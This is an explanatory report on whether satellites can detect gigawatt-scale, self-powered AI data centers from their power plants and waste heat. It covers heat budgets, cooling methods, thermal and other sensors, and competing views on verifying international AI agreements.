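# Detecting large off-grid power plants and their waste heat by satellite

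## What a self-powered data center leaves for satellites to see

Governments, companies and researchers use satellites to check what other people have built and whether it is running. Instruments in orbit record light, heat, radar echoes and gases over a site, and analysts use these physical traces, or signatures, to identify the facility that produced them. The method now matters for artificial intelligence because the largest clusters of AI chips draw about a gigawatt (GW), roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and some generate that power themselves. A site with its own power plant leaves no utility records, but it must still burn fuel, run reactors or cover land with solar panels, and it must release all its heat. If an owner put such a site offshore or in a remote region and told nobody, a rival state or a treaty monitor would have to rely largely on those signatures to detect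 it.

### Power without a grid

Off-grid power is electricity made at or beside the site that uses it, with no supply from a public grid. The trade press uses the term loosely, but *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) reserves it for a data center with no operating grid connection. "Behind-the-meter" is broader and covers any generator on the customer's side of the utility's meter, including one that shares the load with the grid or exports to it. Most published counts cover behind-the-meter plants, so they overstate strictly off-grid capacity.

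Even so, those counts have grown quickly. Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, a survey by the market-intelligence firm Cleanview, found 59 American data centers with plans for about 90 GW of their own generation, of which about 2 GW was running in mid-2026. Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026) cites later Cleanview figures showing that by October the plans had passed 115 GW and 4.9 GW was operating. However, Thomas classed 60% of the capacity in his survey as announcements or early-stage proposals.

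Developers build their own power plants mainly to save time. Thomas reports that a grid connection can take seven years in Virginia's main data center district, and he estimates that an AI data center brings in $10–12 billion a year per gigawatt. Holbrook and colleagues put the cost of a power plant for a one-gigawatt site at about $5 billion. On those figures, starting a year earlier brings in at least twice the cost of the plant, so fuel efficiency matters little. Thomas found only one project that planned to use heavy-duty turbines, which utilities use in their most efficient gas plants. The others were buying trailer-mounted generators, turbines derived from aircraft engines, piston engines and fuel cells. Most of this equipment wastes more of its fuel as heat than an efficient utility plant does, which makes it easier to detect by satellite.

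Local opposition gives developers another reason to consider distant sites. In the latest Heatmap News poll, reported in *The People Who Want Data Centers … in Space!* (2026), 71% of respondents said they would oppose a data center near their home. Some entrepreneurs are now looking to the ocean and to orbit.

Developers have done little to hide these projects. Thomas identified his from permits, company filings and press releases. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reports that almost 90% of the projects in a worldwide count by the research firm BloombergNEF are in the United States. Although the American boom is good evidence that developers can power very large sites without a grid, it does little to show whether anyone could find such a site without the paperwork.

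### How large the sites are

Epoch AI, a research organization that measures trends in AI, keeps the most detailed public record. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, first in November 2026 with about 1,037 megawatts (MW), followed by Colossus 2 in Memphis with 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, with 824 MW. These figures are for IT power, the capacity that the computing hardware needs. Epoch AI usually assumes that cooling and other equipment bring the whole facility's peak power to 1.2 to 1.4 times the IT power. The estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, which for New Carlisle gives a range of about 740 to 1,450 MW.

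The record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and the largest site in the ranking's projections would reach 2,263 MW in 2028. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, China, has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to the same overview.

Colossus 2, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), is the best-documented gigawatt-scale site with its own power plant. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates its capacity at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, meaning the computing capacity of that many Nvidia H100 chips (10,000 H100s draw about 10 MW). Land clearing began in February 2025, and the site had an estimated 239 MW of IT power by that October and 946 MW by mid-June 2026. The gas turbines are across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, on what Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive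 Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* describes as a separate 114-acre site. Holbrook and colleagues report that Mississippi's Permit Board approved a permanent plant there in March 2026, with 41 turbines and 1.2 GW of capacity. An image analyst therefore has two sites to watch, the power plant and the data center.

The nearest example of a strictly off-grid campus is Stargate Frontier in Shackelford County, Texas. Holbrook and colleagues describe it as off-grid, with 1.4 GW of IT capacity, and close to starting operations in September 2026. Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* reports a permit for 620 gas engines with a combined capacity of 2,582 MW, far more than the chips need. Part of the extra capacity runs the cooling, and part is presumably spare, since a site with no grid connection needs its own backup when engines fail.

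### Where a gigawatt goes

A data center that receives 1 GW of electricity, including power for pumps and fans, releases about 1 GW of heat whatever the source of its power. This is because almost all the electricity that computers use ends up as heat. A power plant with efficiency *e* takes in 1/*e* GW of fuel energy to deliver that 1 GW of electricity, and it releases the difference, 1/*e* − 1 GW, as additional heat on site.

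| Source of the 1 GW | Efficiency | Heat released at the power plant | Heat released at the data center | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple-cycle gas turbines | 40% | 1.5 GW | 1 GW | 2.5 GW |
| Combined-cycle gas plant | 58% | 0.7 GW | 1 GW | 1.7 GW |
| Nuclear reactor | 33% | 2.0 GW | 1 GW | 3.0 GW |
| Solar or wind | – | no combustion or condenser heat | 1 GW | 1 GW |

A simple-cycle plant burns gas in a turbine and vents the exhaust. A combined-cycle plant first uses that exhaust to raise steam for another turbine, so it wastes less than half as much heat. Reactors waste more heat than either because their fuel assemblies limit how hot the steam can get. For every fuel-burning plant, the total heat released equals the energy in the fuel, because the electricity also turns to heat a short distance away.

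The table's efficiencies for gas are somewhat high. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) publishes heat rates, the fuel energy in British thermal units (Btu) that a plant uses per kilowatt-hour, and EIA's *What is the efficiency of different types of power plants?* (2024) converts them to efficiencies by dividing 3,412 by the heat rate. For the new plants in EIA's *Assumptions to the Annual Energy Outlook 2025* (2025), this gives 36–37% for simple-cycle turbines and 55% for combined-cycle plants, which raises the waste heat at the plant to about 1.7 and 0.8 GW for each gigawatt delivered. Part of the gap arises because American heat rates conventionally count the energy that water vapor carries off in the exhaust, while turbine makers usually leave it out. Machines already in service are even less efficient. The 2024 averages in EIA's *Average Tested Heat Rates by Prime Mover and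 Energy Source* convert to 31% for gas turbines and 38% for gas piston engines, or 2.2 and 1.6 GW of waste heat.

Developers in a hurry buy these turbines and engines, so a gas-powered site realistically releases a total of 2.5 to a little over 3 GW of heat, about the same as a reactor-powered one. Fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity without burning it, are 53% efficient and add only 0.9 GW of waste heat.

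These figures assume full load. Epoch AI finds that data centers typically average 60–80% of their capacity, so a site rated at 1 GW would release an average of 0.6 to 0.8 GW from its buildings over a typical month. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives the area of the Abilene campus as 875 acres, or 3.5 square kilometers. One gigawatt spread over that area is about 290 watts per square meter, close to what sunlight delivers to a desert, averaged over day and night. If the heat is conspicuous, it is because it leaves through a small part of the site.

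### Three routes for the heat

A current rack of 72 Nvidia chips turns over 100 kilowatts of power into heat on about half a square meter of floor. Liquid running through metal plates on the chips passes the heat to a water loop, which carries it outdoors. Epoch AI points out that the power density is too high for the operator to just blow air out through the walls, so the cooling equipment has to stand outside. Steam power plants have the same problem on a larger scale, because they must condense their steam before they can boil it again. Simple-cycle gas turbines, however, discharge most of their waste heat directly in the exhaust, as the World Nuclear Association's *Cooling Power Plants* notes, so they need little cooling equipment.

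Wet cooling towers get rid of heat by evaporating water. Warm water falls through a rising current of air, a small share evaporates, and the rest returns to the condenser or chiller. Carrying away 1 GW by evaporation alone takes about 400 liters of water a second. The moist air often condenses above the tower into a visible vapor plume, though some hybrid designs add a dry section to suppress it. At a large plant, natural-draft towers may need to be over 200 meters tall, while fan-driven towers stay under 50 meters.

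Dry air coolers use fans to push air past finned tubes, like a car radiator. They use almost no water, but air takes up heat poorly, so they need far more equipment to remove the same amount of heat. In September 2025, Epoch AI counted 121 air-cooled chillers at Colossus 2, enough for about 200 MW. At that rate, a gigawatt would need around 600, though the site has since added large arrays of a different type of dry cooler. In thermal images, the fans and tubes show up better than the warm air above them because air is nearly transparent at the wavelengths thermal cameras use.

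The last place the heat can go is a body of water. In once-through cooling, the plant draws water from a river, lake or sea, runs it past the condenser and returns it warmer. The World Nuclear Association gives a flow of about 90 cubic meters a second for a 1,600 MW reactor in Britain. At 35% efficiency, such a reactor sheds about 3 GW of heat, enough to warm that flow by about 8 °C. A data center releasing 1 GW of heat the same way would need about 30 cubic meters a second for the same rise. American law restricts hot discharges because they harm aquatic life, but a government hiding a site might discharge hot water anyway.

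The choice of route also limits where a site can be. For now, a gigawatt of nuclear power most likely needs a coast, a lake or a good-sized river, while gas turbines with dry-cooled chips can go almost anywhere that has fuel. In 2012, 74% of the world's nuclear plants used once-through cooling. The only nuclear power plant to routinely use direct air cooling was Bilibino, in the Russian Arctic, whose reactors were very small and the last of which closed at the end of 2025. Some small modular reactor designs offer dry cooling, which may in time widen the choice of nuclear sites.

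### The sensors

Visible-light cameras give the finest detail. Their spatial resolution, the ground size of one image pixel, is about 30 centimeters on the best commercial satellites and 10 meters on Europe's free Sentinel-2. A 12-meter trailer carrying a gas turbine is about 40 pixels long in the commercial images and about one pixel long in Sentinel-2's. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* used such images to compare construction at Colossus in Memphis and at a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with the companies' announced milestones. Cameras need daylight, and they show what equipment is present better than whether it is running, since a bank of chillers looks much the same on or off.

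Thermal infrared sensors record radiation at wavelengths of roughly 8 to 14 micrometers. Surfaces at ordinary temperatures emit this radiation themselves, so the sensors also work at night. Good instruments can distinguish temperature differences of about a tenth of a degree or less from noise. The usual difficulty is pixel size. The thermal pixels of the American Landsat 8 and 9 satellites are 100 meters across, so each covers 10,000 square meters. If 1,000 square meters of cooling equipment inside one pixel is 20 °C warmer than its surroundings, the pixel's average rises by only about 2 °C. A good instrument can easily detect that, but a dark roof can differ from a neighboring field by as much, so the analyst still has to determine what caused the warmth.

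Synthetic-aperture radar sends out its own microwave pulses, so it can form images day and night and through cloud. It combines the echoes collected along the satellite's path to produce images as sharp as those from a far longer antenna. Radar does not measure temperature, but metal structures return strong echoes, and comparing two images taken weeks apart reveals new buildings or moved earth.

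Gas-measuring spectrometers split sunlight reflected from the ground into narrow wavelength bands to detect the absorption patterns of particular gases, such as nitrogen dioxide, carbon dioxide and methane. One of the best known, TROPOMI on the European Sentinel-5P satellite, covers nearly the whole globe every day in pixels of about 5.5 by 3.5 kilometers. A plant is easier to detect if it emits gas at a high rate and little else nearby burns fuel. Nuclear reactors and solar farms emit almost none of these gases, so these instruments have almost nothing to detect.

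Night-light sensors are cameras that detect faint visible light. The American VIIRS instruments pass over most places every night with a resolution of about 750 meters, enough to pick up a lit construction camp in a desert or on a dark stretch of sea. Visible light is the easiest signature to remove, since the operator can switch off or shield the lamps.

Revisit time, the interval between two chances to image the same place, matters as much as sharpness. Each Landsat satellite returns every 16 days, and the pair together every 8. Cloud lengthens the wait because it blocks thermal infrared as well as visible light. If the sky over a site is clear on one pass in three, an 8-day revisit produces a usable image about every 24 days. That is often enough to follow a building project like Colossus 2, which took about 16 months to reach its present size, but not to reliably show an inspector whether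 a plant ran last week. The sharpest satellites also cover less ground, because they photograph narrow strips, and someone has to choose where to point them.

### Watching, finding and identifying

Detecting a self-powered data center by satellite can therefore mean tasks of very different difficulty. The easiest is watching a known site, where the analyst already has the coordinates, orders sharp images and compares them over time. Cleanview did this in April 2026 with Project Matador, a Texas campus whose developer's website said the first stage of construction was complete. The images showed no vertical construction on any of the data center buildings, and no progress from one month to the next.

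Finding an unknown site means searching a region or an ocean without coordinates, which public trackers rarely attempt. Epoch AI finds candidates through company announcements, news reports, databases and social media, then checks imagery and permits. Cleanview similarly began with air and construction permits when it found a 7.5 GW gas plant for Amazon data centers in Texas, according to Khaleej Times' *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom* (2026). It then used satellite images to confirm that clearing had begun at the location listed in the permits, and asked Amazon about the project. In September 2026, Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. Some of the gap is deliberate, because the database concentrates on large and recent sites, but most of the rest was missing even though nobody was trying to hide it.

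Identifying a site's use can fail even when the other two tasks succeed. Epoch AI treats rows of giant chillers beside a large building as a strong clue that the site is a data center. But the chillers do not show whether the chips inside are training a new model, answering customers' questions or doing ordinary cloud work, and one facility can do all of these at once. Epoch AI lists Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI as the users of Colossus 2. Images of the roof could not have identified the two outside customers, which Epoch AI learned of from reports of their agreements to use the site.

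## Three views on whether a gigawatt can be hidden

Researchers who study how governments could verify limits on AI disagree about whether a large data center can stay secret. Some hold that a gigawatt data center is too large to hide from satellites. Others reply that satellite images of a large facility don't show what it is, and that a careful state could hide one completely. A third, more modest view is that satellite images can help inspectors decide where to go, even if they don't show what inspectors will find there.

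Few people hold only one of these views, because detecting heat, recognizing its source and proving a violation are different tasks. Most of the argument comes from three surveys of verification methods: *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND that had not yet been peer reviewed. Each survey supports at least two of the views. All three are based on literature reviews and expert consultation, not on measurements of data centers from orbit, so their assessments are judgments about what satellites ought to be able to do.

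### Too large to hide

An owner can put a roof over the turbines or drape netting over a building site, but the facility must still release its heat. Wasil and colleagues call infrared imaging "particularly promising" for finding concealed data centers. They think the heat from computing hardware is difficult to mask and could reveal a large facility that cameras had missed.

A site this large is harder to hide because it must shed gigawatts of heat for as long as its chips run. The owner must hide it from every satellite on every clear pass for years, including the long construction period, while an observer has to notice it only once. The observer can also look for signs other than heat. Wasil and colleagues expect the sharpest commercial cameras to pick out specialized cooling units and even the movement of computing equipment. They suggest that image-classification software, which nuclear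 analysts have already tried, could help with the search. None of these methods requires the observed country's permission.

Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of visual and infrared satellites "High" and estimate that governments could use either within a year. They expect cameras to detect the construction of data centers and power infrastructure, and thermal sensors to detect data centers in operation. They propose steady temperature as the thermal sign of a data center. Bare ground and ordinary roofs warm by day and cool at night, but a data center runs and cools its chips around the clock, so its temperature may stay within a narrow range.

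A "high" rating means that Scher and Thiergart know of no major technological hurdle. It reflects how ready the technology is, not the chance that a search would find a hidden site. They also assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. They describe their ratings as quick and preliminary, and have low confidence in most of them.

Scher and Thiergart provide better support for this view in an appendix, although they argue there against relying on it. They want governments to track AI chips rather than hunt for data centers, mainly because small clusters are easy to hide. But they concede that 100,000 H100s in one data center would be "a large and likely detectable quantity". A gigawatt is nearly eight times the roughly 130 MW they estimate that many chips would draw.

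Companies that sell thermal images make stronger claims. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* reports that one of them, SatVu, said its image made clear which parts of the facility were active and which were dormant. SatVu was describing its own product, and it already knew where to point the satellite.

### Visible but misread, or out of sight

Scher and Thiergart rate visual satellites highly, but they warn in the same table that the images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers. The images may not even distinguish data centers from other industrial buildings, although cooling equipment could help. They cite a 2024 estimate that AI accounted for less than a fifth of data centers' power consumption. The share has probably grown since, but a search for data centers would still turn up many unrelated to AI.

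That problem is smaller for larger sites, because few ordinary data centers come anywhere near a gigawatt. But some smelters and many power plants do. Wasil and colleagues point out that a state could disguise a data center as a power plant or place it inside one. This would be easier for an off-grid site, which already has a power plant. A reactor-powered site that delivers 1 GW to its computers releases about 3 GW of heat. A 1.5 GW nuclear plant that sold all its electricity would release the same amount. An observer who measured the heat perfectly could therefore still mistake the site for a somewhat larger plant that sells its electricity.

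A state might also try to avoid detection altogether. Wasil and colleagues say it could defeat remote sensing by building underground or by pumping the heat into a large body of water. Baker and colleagues similarly expect underwater or otherwise hidden data centers to be hard to detect from satellite images and public information if the builder also has strong operational security, meaning that it keeps its plans, purchases and staff from revealing the project.

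Holders of this view reject the American building boom as evidence against them. Scher and Thiergart consider a government willing to spend billions of dollars to evade an agreement, and they caution against assuming that a state could only do what companies now do to save money. A government with a reason to hide could accept a slower, costlier and less efficient design.

A state could also split the gigawatt across many sites. Developers are getting better at distributed training, in which separate clusters work on one model over long-distance links. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips, which would draw about 6 MW. Reaching a gigawatt would take roughly 170 such clusters, and the state would have to build and supply each one and keep it secret. The case that a state could hide 5,000 chips is much stronger than the case that it could hide a gigawatt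 in one place, and Scher and Thiergart mostly argue the former.

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that hiding a site has drawbacks. A state that wanted an underwater data center might have to hire one of the few companies with experience building them, and the company's employees could talk. Burying the site or disguising it as another kind of facility would also cost more and involve more accomplices than building in the open. Satellites might therefore help expose a site they never detect, because an owner trying to evade them may have to let more people know about the project.

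### A reason to send inspectors

Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of verification, such as security features in AI chips, interviews with staff and programs for whistleblowers. They think any one of these, fully developed, could verify compliance on its own. They put satellite images, including infrared, in a separate group of 15 supplementary mechanisms that they consider too narrow in scope or too easy to circumvent. They write that images could still help to identify hidden AI data centers, "especially in combination with inspections of suspect sites".

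Images, news reports or social media posts point to a suspicious site, and inspectors then go inside. They can count the chips, check serial numbers and ask for records of how the chips have been used, none of which is possible from orbit. An image only needs to be suspicious enough to justify an inspection.

Nuclear inspectors already combine states' declarations with intelligence tips and satellite images. Under nonproliferation treaties, states declare their nuclear material, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the declared facilities. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how the agency looks for undeclared facilities. It also takes voluntary tips from national intelligence services, which have spies and satellites, and then investigates the suspect site. Wasil and colleagues report that the IAEA also uses satellite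 images itself to evaluate what states have told it and to plan inspections.

History supports using leads and inspectors together, because neither is enough alone. An earlier version of these safeguards concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. Iraq came close to developing nuclear weapons despite inspections, and governments greatly strengthened the system afterwards.

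The same history includes a counterexample. Baker notes that under some of their arms treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union tracked each other's deployed nuclear weapons using only satellites and, presumably, spies. That presumably worked because a missile launcher is fairly distinctive and has one purpose. AI chips have many permitted uses, so a data center that breaks a rule can look exactly like one that follows it. Satellites alone might be enough to verify an outright ban on gigawatt-scale sites, but they could not verify a treaty that allowed such sites and restricted what their owners trained there.

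This view also depends on the state letting inspectors in. A rival government with no treaty has no right to send any, so it can follow up an image only with its other intelligence sources, such as informants and intercepted communications. The case for pairing images with inspections is therefore strong for a treaty monitor but much weaker for a rival state.

### What off-grid power changes

Governments could also look for large users of electricity without satellites. Wasil and colleagues suggest monitoring energy use, either with grid data obtained by spying or with devices that measure activity on the grid, and using that to estimate roughly how much computing a site does. Neither method works for an off-grid site.

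In exchange, the owner adds a power plant to the scene, and analysts already use such plants as evidence that chips are running. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes a note on one data center whose turbines looked connected, with little construction around them. The note's author concluded from this and from earlier tweets by Elon Musk that 110,000 Nvidia chips were operational. The turbines were evidence that the site was running, but the chip count presumably came from the tweets.

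What else a power plant reveals depends on its energy source:

- A gigawatt from simple-cycle gas turbines at 36% efficiency burns about 6 million cubic meters of gas a day. On land this calls for a pipeline or a gas field nearby. Offshore it could mean a large tanker of liquefied gas about every two and a half weeks.
- A reactor needs fuel deliveries only rarely, so the search for one would concentrate on coasts, lakes and large rivers rather than on supply routes.
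- Solar farms yield roughly 10 watts per square meter of land, averaged over day and night. A gigawatt would cover about 100 square kilometers, nearly 30 times the area of the Abilene campus, and would also need batteries to get through the night.

Scher and Thiergart list off-grid generation among the things intelligence services could watch, but add that a state may be able to generate substantial power covertly. They give the example of naval reactors, which on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. The United States has at least 100 naval reactors of various sizes. Governments can therefore build compact power plants, but a gigawatt would take several of the largest reactors, and all of them would have to release waste heat.

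A missing grid connection can be a clue. Power plants normally send their output away along high-voltage lines, which run for many kilometers on tall pylons. If a large plant in an empty region has no such lines, an analyst will want to know who is using the electricity. An owner could avoid this question by putting the data center beside an existing plant and diverting part of its output. The plant would already have lines, so an observer would have to find out how much power still flowed through them.

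### Where the disagreements lie

Because holders of the different views share many assumptions, their dispute comes down to a handful of points:

- Can a satellite measure the heat of a site on land, or only show that some of its surfaces are warm? A measurement could test an owner's claim about how much power the site uses, which a warm patch alone could not.
- Does the heat remain visible once it goes into water? Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, think it unlikely outside shallow, calm water, though they expect images to reveal more during construction and maintenance. A plant on the coast that discharges warm water near the surface may be easier to detect than machines on the seabed.
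- How much do structures and exhaust gases add? If analysts can recognize turbines, reactors and cooling equipment by shape, they depend less on thermal images. Exhaust could add evidence that a gas plant is running.
- Can anyone find an unknown site and tell it apart from other industry? Epoch AI's database grew from an estimated 15% of the world's AI computing capacity in November 2025, the figure that 404 Media reports, to 44% in September 2026. That is rapid progress, but a secret project would try not to leave the public traces that Epoch AI starts from.
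- How far do concealment and smaller sites weaken detection? Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, consider satellites reliable above about 10 MW, which is a hundredth of a gigawatt, but a state that hides its sites on purpose could raise that limit.
- Does a detection lead anywhere? A monitor with inspection rights can act on a weak suspicion. A rival state may have to decide what to do while it is still unsure what the building is for.

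## Can satellites measure the heat of a site on land?

Thermal satellites can show how warm a site's surfaces are, but calculating how many megawatts of heat the site releases takes further steps, each of which needs information that an outsider may not have. In practice, detecting a site's heat on land depends on whether some surface there gets warm enough, over a large enough area, to stand out from its surroundings.

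### From radiation to temperature

Every surface emits radiation, and it emits more as it warms. The total is *εσT*⁴ watts per square meter, where *T* is the temperature in kelvins, *σ* is a constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸) and *ε* is the emissivity, the fraction of the theoretical maximum that the material emits. At 27 °C, or 300 K, a surface with an emissivity of 1 emits about 460 watts per square meter, and each additional degree adds about 6 more.

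The atmosphere absorbs much of this radiation but is fairly clear in the 8–14 micrometer band that most thermal sensors use. The detector records radiance, which is the power arriving from one direction within a band of wavelengths. Bernstein (2001), in *Monitoring Large Enrichment Plants Using Thermal Imagery from Commercial Satellites*, gives the formula that turns radiance *L* into temperature for the older Landsat 5:

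*T* = *K*₂ / ln(*K*₁/*L* + 1)

*K*₁ and *K*₂ are calibration constants for the instrument. Landsat 5 stored each pixel's radiance as a whole number from 0 to 255, and at 27 °C one step corresponds to about 0.4 °C.

Correcting the satellite's measurement for emissivity and the atmosphere gives the land surface temperature, which NCEO's *Land Surface Temperature* describes as how hot the ground would feel to the touch. Weather stations measure the temperature of the air 2 meters above the ground. The two usually track each other closely, according to Eos' *Satellites Can Accurately Take Earth's Temperature*. They may not do so near a data center, because it puts nearly all its heat into the air.

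Emissivity is a common source of error. Most nonmetallic surfaces have values between 0.85 and 1, while bare metal can be far lower. Zhang and von Hippel (2000), in *Using Commercial Imaging Satellites to Detect the Operation of Plutonium-Production Reactors*, calculate that two surfaces at the same temperature will appear to differ by 1 °C if their emissivities differ by 1.3%. A new roof coating could easily change emissivity by that much. Bernstein wanted inspectors to measure each roof's emissivity on the ground and check it periodically, but a rival state could not do this.

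Humid air weakens the signal from the ground and adds radiation of its own. Without a correction, this can shift the measured temperature by several degrees. The shift is about the same for a building and the field next to it, so analysts mostly rely on the temperature difference between the two.

The effects of sun and wind are harder to remove because they differ between surfaces. A roof warms quickly in sunlight, whereas soil conducts much of the heat downward. Bernstein estimated that the sun could add 10–15 °C to the temperature difference between a large industrial roof and its surroundings, as much as the machinery inside might. A night image avoids most of the sun's effect. He also calculated that a steady 15-mile-an-hour wind could cool the same roof by about 15 °C, and recommended discarding images taken on windy days.

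### Small warm objects in large pixels

Each thermal pixel is an average, so an object that fills a fraction *f* of it and is Δ*T* warmer than its surroundings raises the pixel's temperature by roughly *f* × Δ*T*. For example, a surface that fills 5% of a pixel and is 20 °C warmer than its surroundings adds about 1 °C. For Landsat 8 and 9, 5% of a pixel is 500 square meters, a little more than a basketball court.

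Under Zhang and von Hippel's test for detection, an object's area times its excess temperature must be at least the pixel's area times the smallest temperature difference the sensor can detect. For a 100-meter pixel and a sensitivity of 0.1 °C, the threshold is 1,000 m²·°C, so 100 square meters of equipment would have to be at least 10 °C warmer than its surroundings. In practice, ordinary variation in the landscape usually limits detection much more than the sensor's noise does.

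Satellites can barely detect warm air because gas molecules emit only at certain wavelengths, and the same kinds of molecules higher in the atmosphere absorb most of that radiation before it reaches space. Clear air emits almost nothing at the wavelengths that do get through. Water droplets emit across the whole thermal infrared range, including the wavelengths that reach space. A thermal sensor can therefore detect a cooling tower's plume only where droplets also make it visible to the eye, although the sensor can still detect it at night and against snow.

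Landsat can detect the cooling equipment. A gigawatt would need about 600 chillers, and if each has about 35 square meters of warm surface facing the sky, the total is 21,000 square meters. If that surface is 10 °C warmer than its surroundings, its signal is about 200 times the detection threshold for a single Landsat pixel. If the gaps between the units take up as much area as the units themselves, the equipment would fill about four pixels and make each about 5 °C warmer than the surrounding pixels.

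The exhaust stacks of a gas-fired site also emit thermal radiation. Suppose the inner walls of a turbine's stack are at 450 °C and a satellite can see them through an opening 3 meters across. At a wavelength of 10 micrometers, those walls would emit about 19 times as much per square meter as ground at 27 °C, and one stack would make a Landsat pixel appear about 0.8 °C warmer. The stacks of a plant with 41 turbines, the number that Mississippi approved for Colossus 2, could have a stronger thermal signature than the cooling equipment, unless silencers or heat-recovery equipment block the view of the hot walls.

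### Thermal sensors past and present

Wavelength also limits how sharp a thermal image can be. Thermal infrared waves are about 20 times longer than visible light waves, so a thermal telescope needs a mirror 20 times wider to resolve the same detail from the same height. Zhang and von Hippel estimated that satellite optics with 1-meter resolution in visible light would produce thermal pixels about 20 meters wide.

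| Sensor | Launch | Thermal pixel | Sensitivity | Revisit time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat 5 | 1984 | 120 m | 0.5–1 °C | 16 days |
| Landsat 7 | 1999 | 60 m | 0.5–1 °C | 16 days |
| ASTER | 1999 | 90 m | 0.2 °C | 16 days |
| MODIS (two satellites) | 1999 and 2002 | about 1 km | about 0.05 °C | daily |
| Landsat 8 and 9 | 2013 and 2021 | 100 m | about 0.1 °C or better | 8 days together |
| HotSat-1 (commercial) | June 2023, failed December 2023 | 3.5 m | – | on request |
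| HotSat-2 (commercial) | March 2026 | about 3.5 m | – | on request |

The figures for Landsat 5, Landsat 7 and ASTER come from Zhang and von Hippel. Public thermal sensors have since become more sensitive but no sharper, and Landsat 7 had smaller thermal pixels than its successors. The large gain in sharpness came from the HotSat satellites, owned by the British company SatVu. In The National's *Heat-tracking satellite can see inside conflict zone buildings* (2026), SatVu's chief executive, Anthony Baker, compares HotSat with Landsat: "We can see a vehicle, they can see a building." The article describes SatVu's cameras as 30 times more powerful than Landsat's, which is about the ratio of 100-meter pixels to 3.5-meter ones.

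HotSat-2 is the only SatVu satellite that is clearly working now. HotSat-1 lasted about six months. The *Satellite* entry in the World Meteorological Organization's catalog lists HotSat-2 as operational and gives its launch date as March 30, 2026. SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026) dates the start of its commercial service to the end of June. HotSat-3's status is less clear. A later article in The National says it launched in April, but on April 29 SatVu (2026) still expected it to join "later this year". The article probably refers to HotSat-2, which began returning images at about the time the article describes.

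The HotSat cameras get some of their sharpness from using shorter wavelengths. According to SatVu's launch announcement (2026), HotSat-2 works in the mid-wave infrared, at roughly 3 to 5 micrometers. A telescope resolves detail 2.5 times finer at 4 micrometers than at 10. Contrast also improves, because a surface at 47 °C emits about twice as much radiation as one at 27 °C at 4 micrometers, but only a third more at 10. However, ordinary surfaces emit much less mid-wave radiation in total, and reflected sunlight contaminates daytime images. HotSat-2 passes over a given place at around noon and midnight, so it can use the midnight pass to avoid the sunlight.

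A single satellite that photographs sites on request is suited to watching known places. More satellites may follow, though space companies often miss their target dates. Payload's *SatVu Positions Thermal Imaging as the Missing EO Layer* describes a plan for ten satellites that could image a site up to 20 times a day. Hydrosat (2026) announced Osiris in September, a constellation meant to combine high-resolution thermal images with daily coverage of broad areas, which would help more with searching for unknown sites. *Hydrosat Advances Sovereign Thermal Imaging Offering with Complementary Nyktòs and Osiris Programs* (Faleti, 2026) reports that the company is also developing a sharper system for government surveillance customers. *India's SatLeo Labs wants to build a 'thermometer for Earth' in space* (Kuthunur, 2026) reports that the startup launched a test payload in October and plans 15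 satellites with pixels under 10 meters by early 2030.

A state with its own reconnaissance satellites can presumably match or beat today's commercial thermal images. In 2000, Zhang and von Hippel cited reports that American KH-12 spy satellites resolve 10 centimeters in visible light and carry thermal cameras. If the visible and thermal cameras share a telescope, the thermal pixels could be as small as 2 meters.

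### A gigawatt of heat at a uranium plant

The closest precedent for a gigawatt data center is a gaseous-diffusion plant, an older kind of uranium-enrichment facility. Compressors force uranium hexafluoride gas through a long series of stages with porous barriers, and each stage slightly enriches the gas in the lighter isotope. The Portsmouth plant in Ohio had about 4,000 stages in three buildings that covered 36 hectares. It typically drew about 1,000 MW of electricity, nearly all of which became heat.

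Zhang and von Hippel studied whether outsiders could use commercial satellite images to confirm that such plants, and the reactors that made plutonium for weapons, had shut down. Commercial images with 1-meter resolution were only just becoming available, so the researchers used declassified pictures of similar sharpness from Corona, an American spy-satellite program. A 1971 picture of Seversk, in Siberia, shows vapor inside and above the cooling towers of two plutonium-production reactors. Each tower could remove 200–250 MW of heat, so removing a gigawatt would take four or five towers.

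They also modeled the length of the visible plume. At 20 °C, it would be 50 to 500 meters long at 80% humidity and 20 to 200 meters long at 50% humidity, depending on how turbulent the air was. Even if droplets were present only in the mouth of the tower, an area of about 700 square meters would be about 14.5 °C warmer than the ground. Landsat 7 or ASTER could detect that difference, but it was borderline for Landsat 5. They thought the method would probably fail at Israel's Dimona reactor, because the plant is small and the desert air is dry enough to remove the plume.

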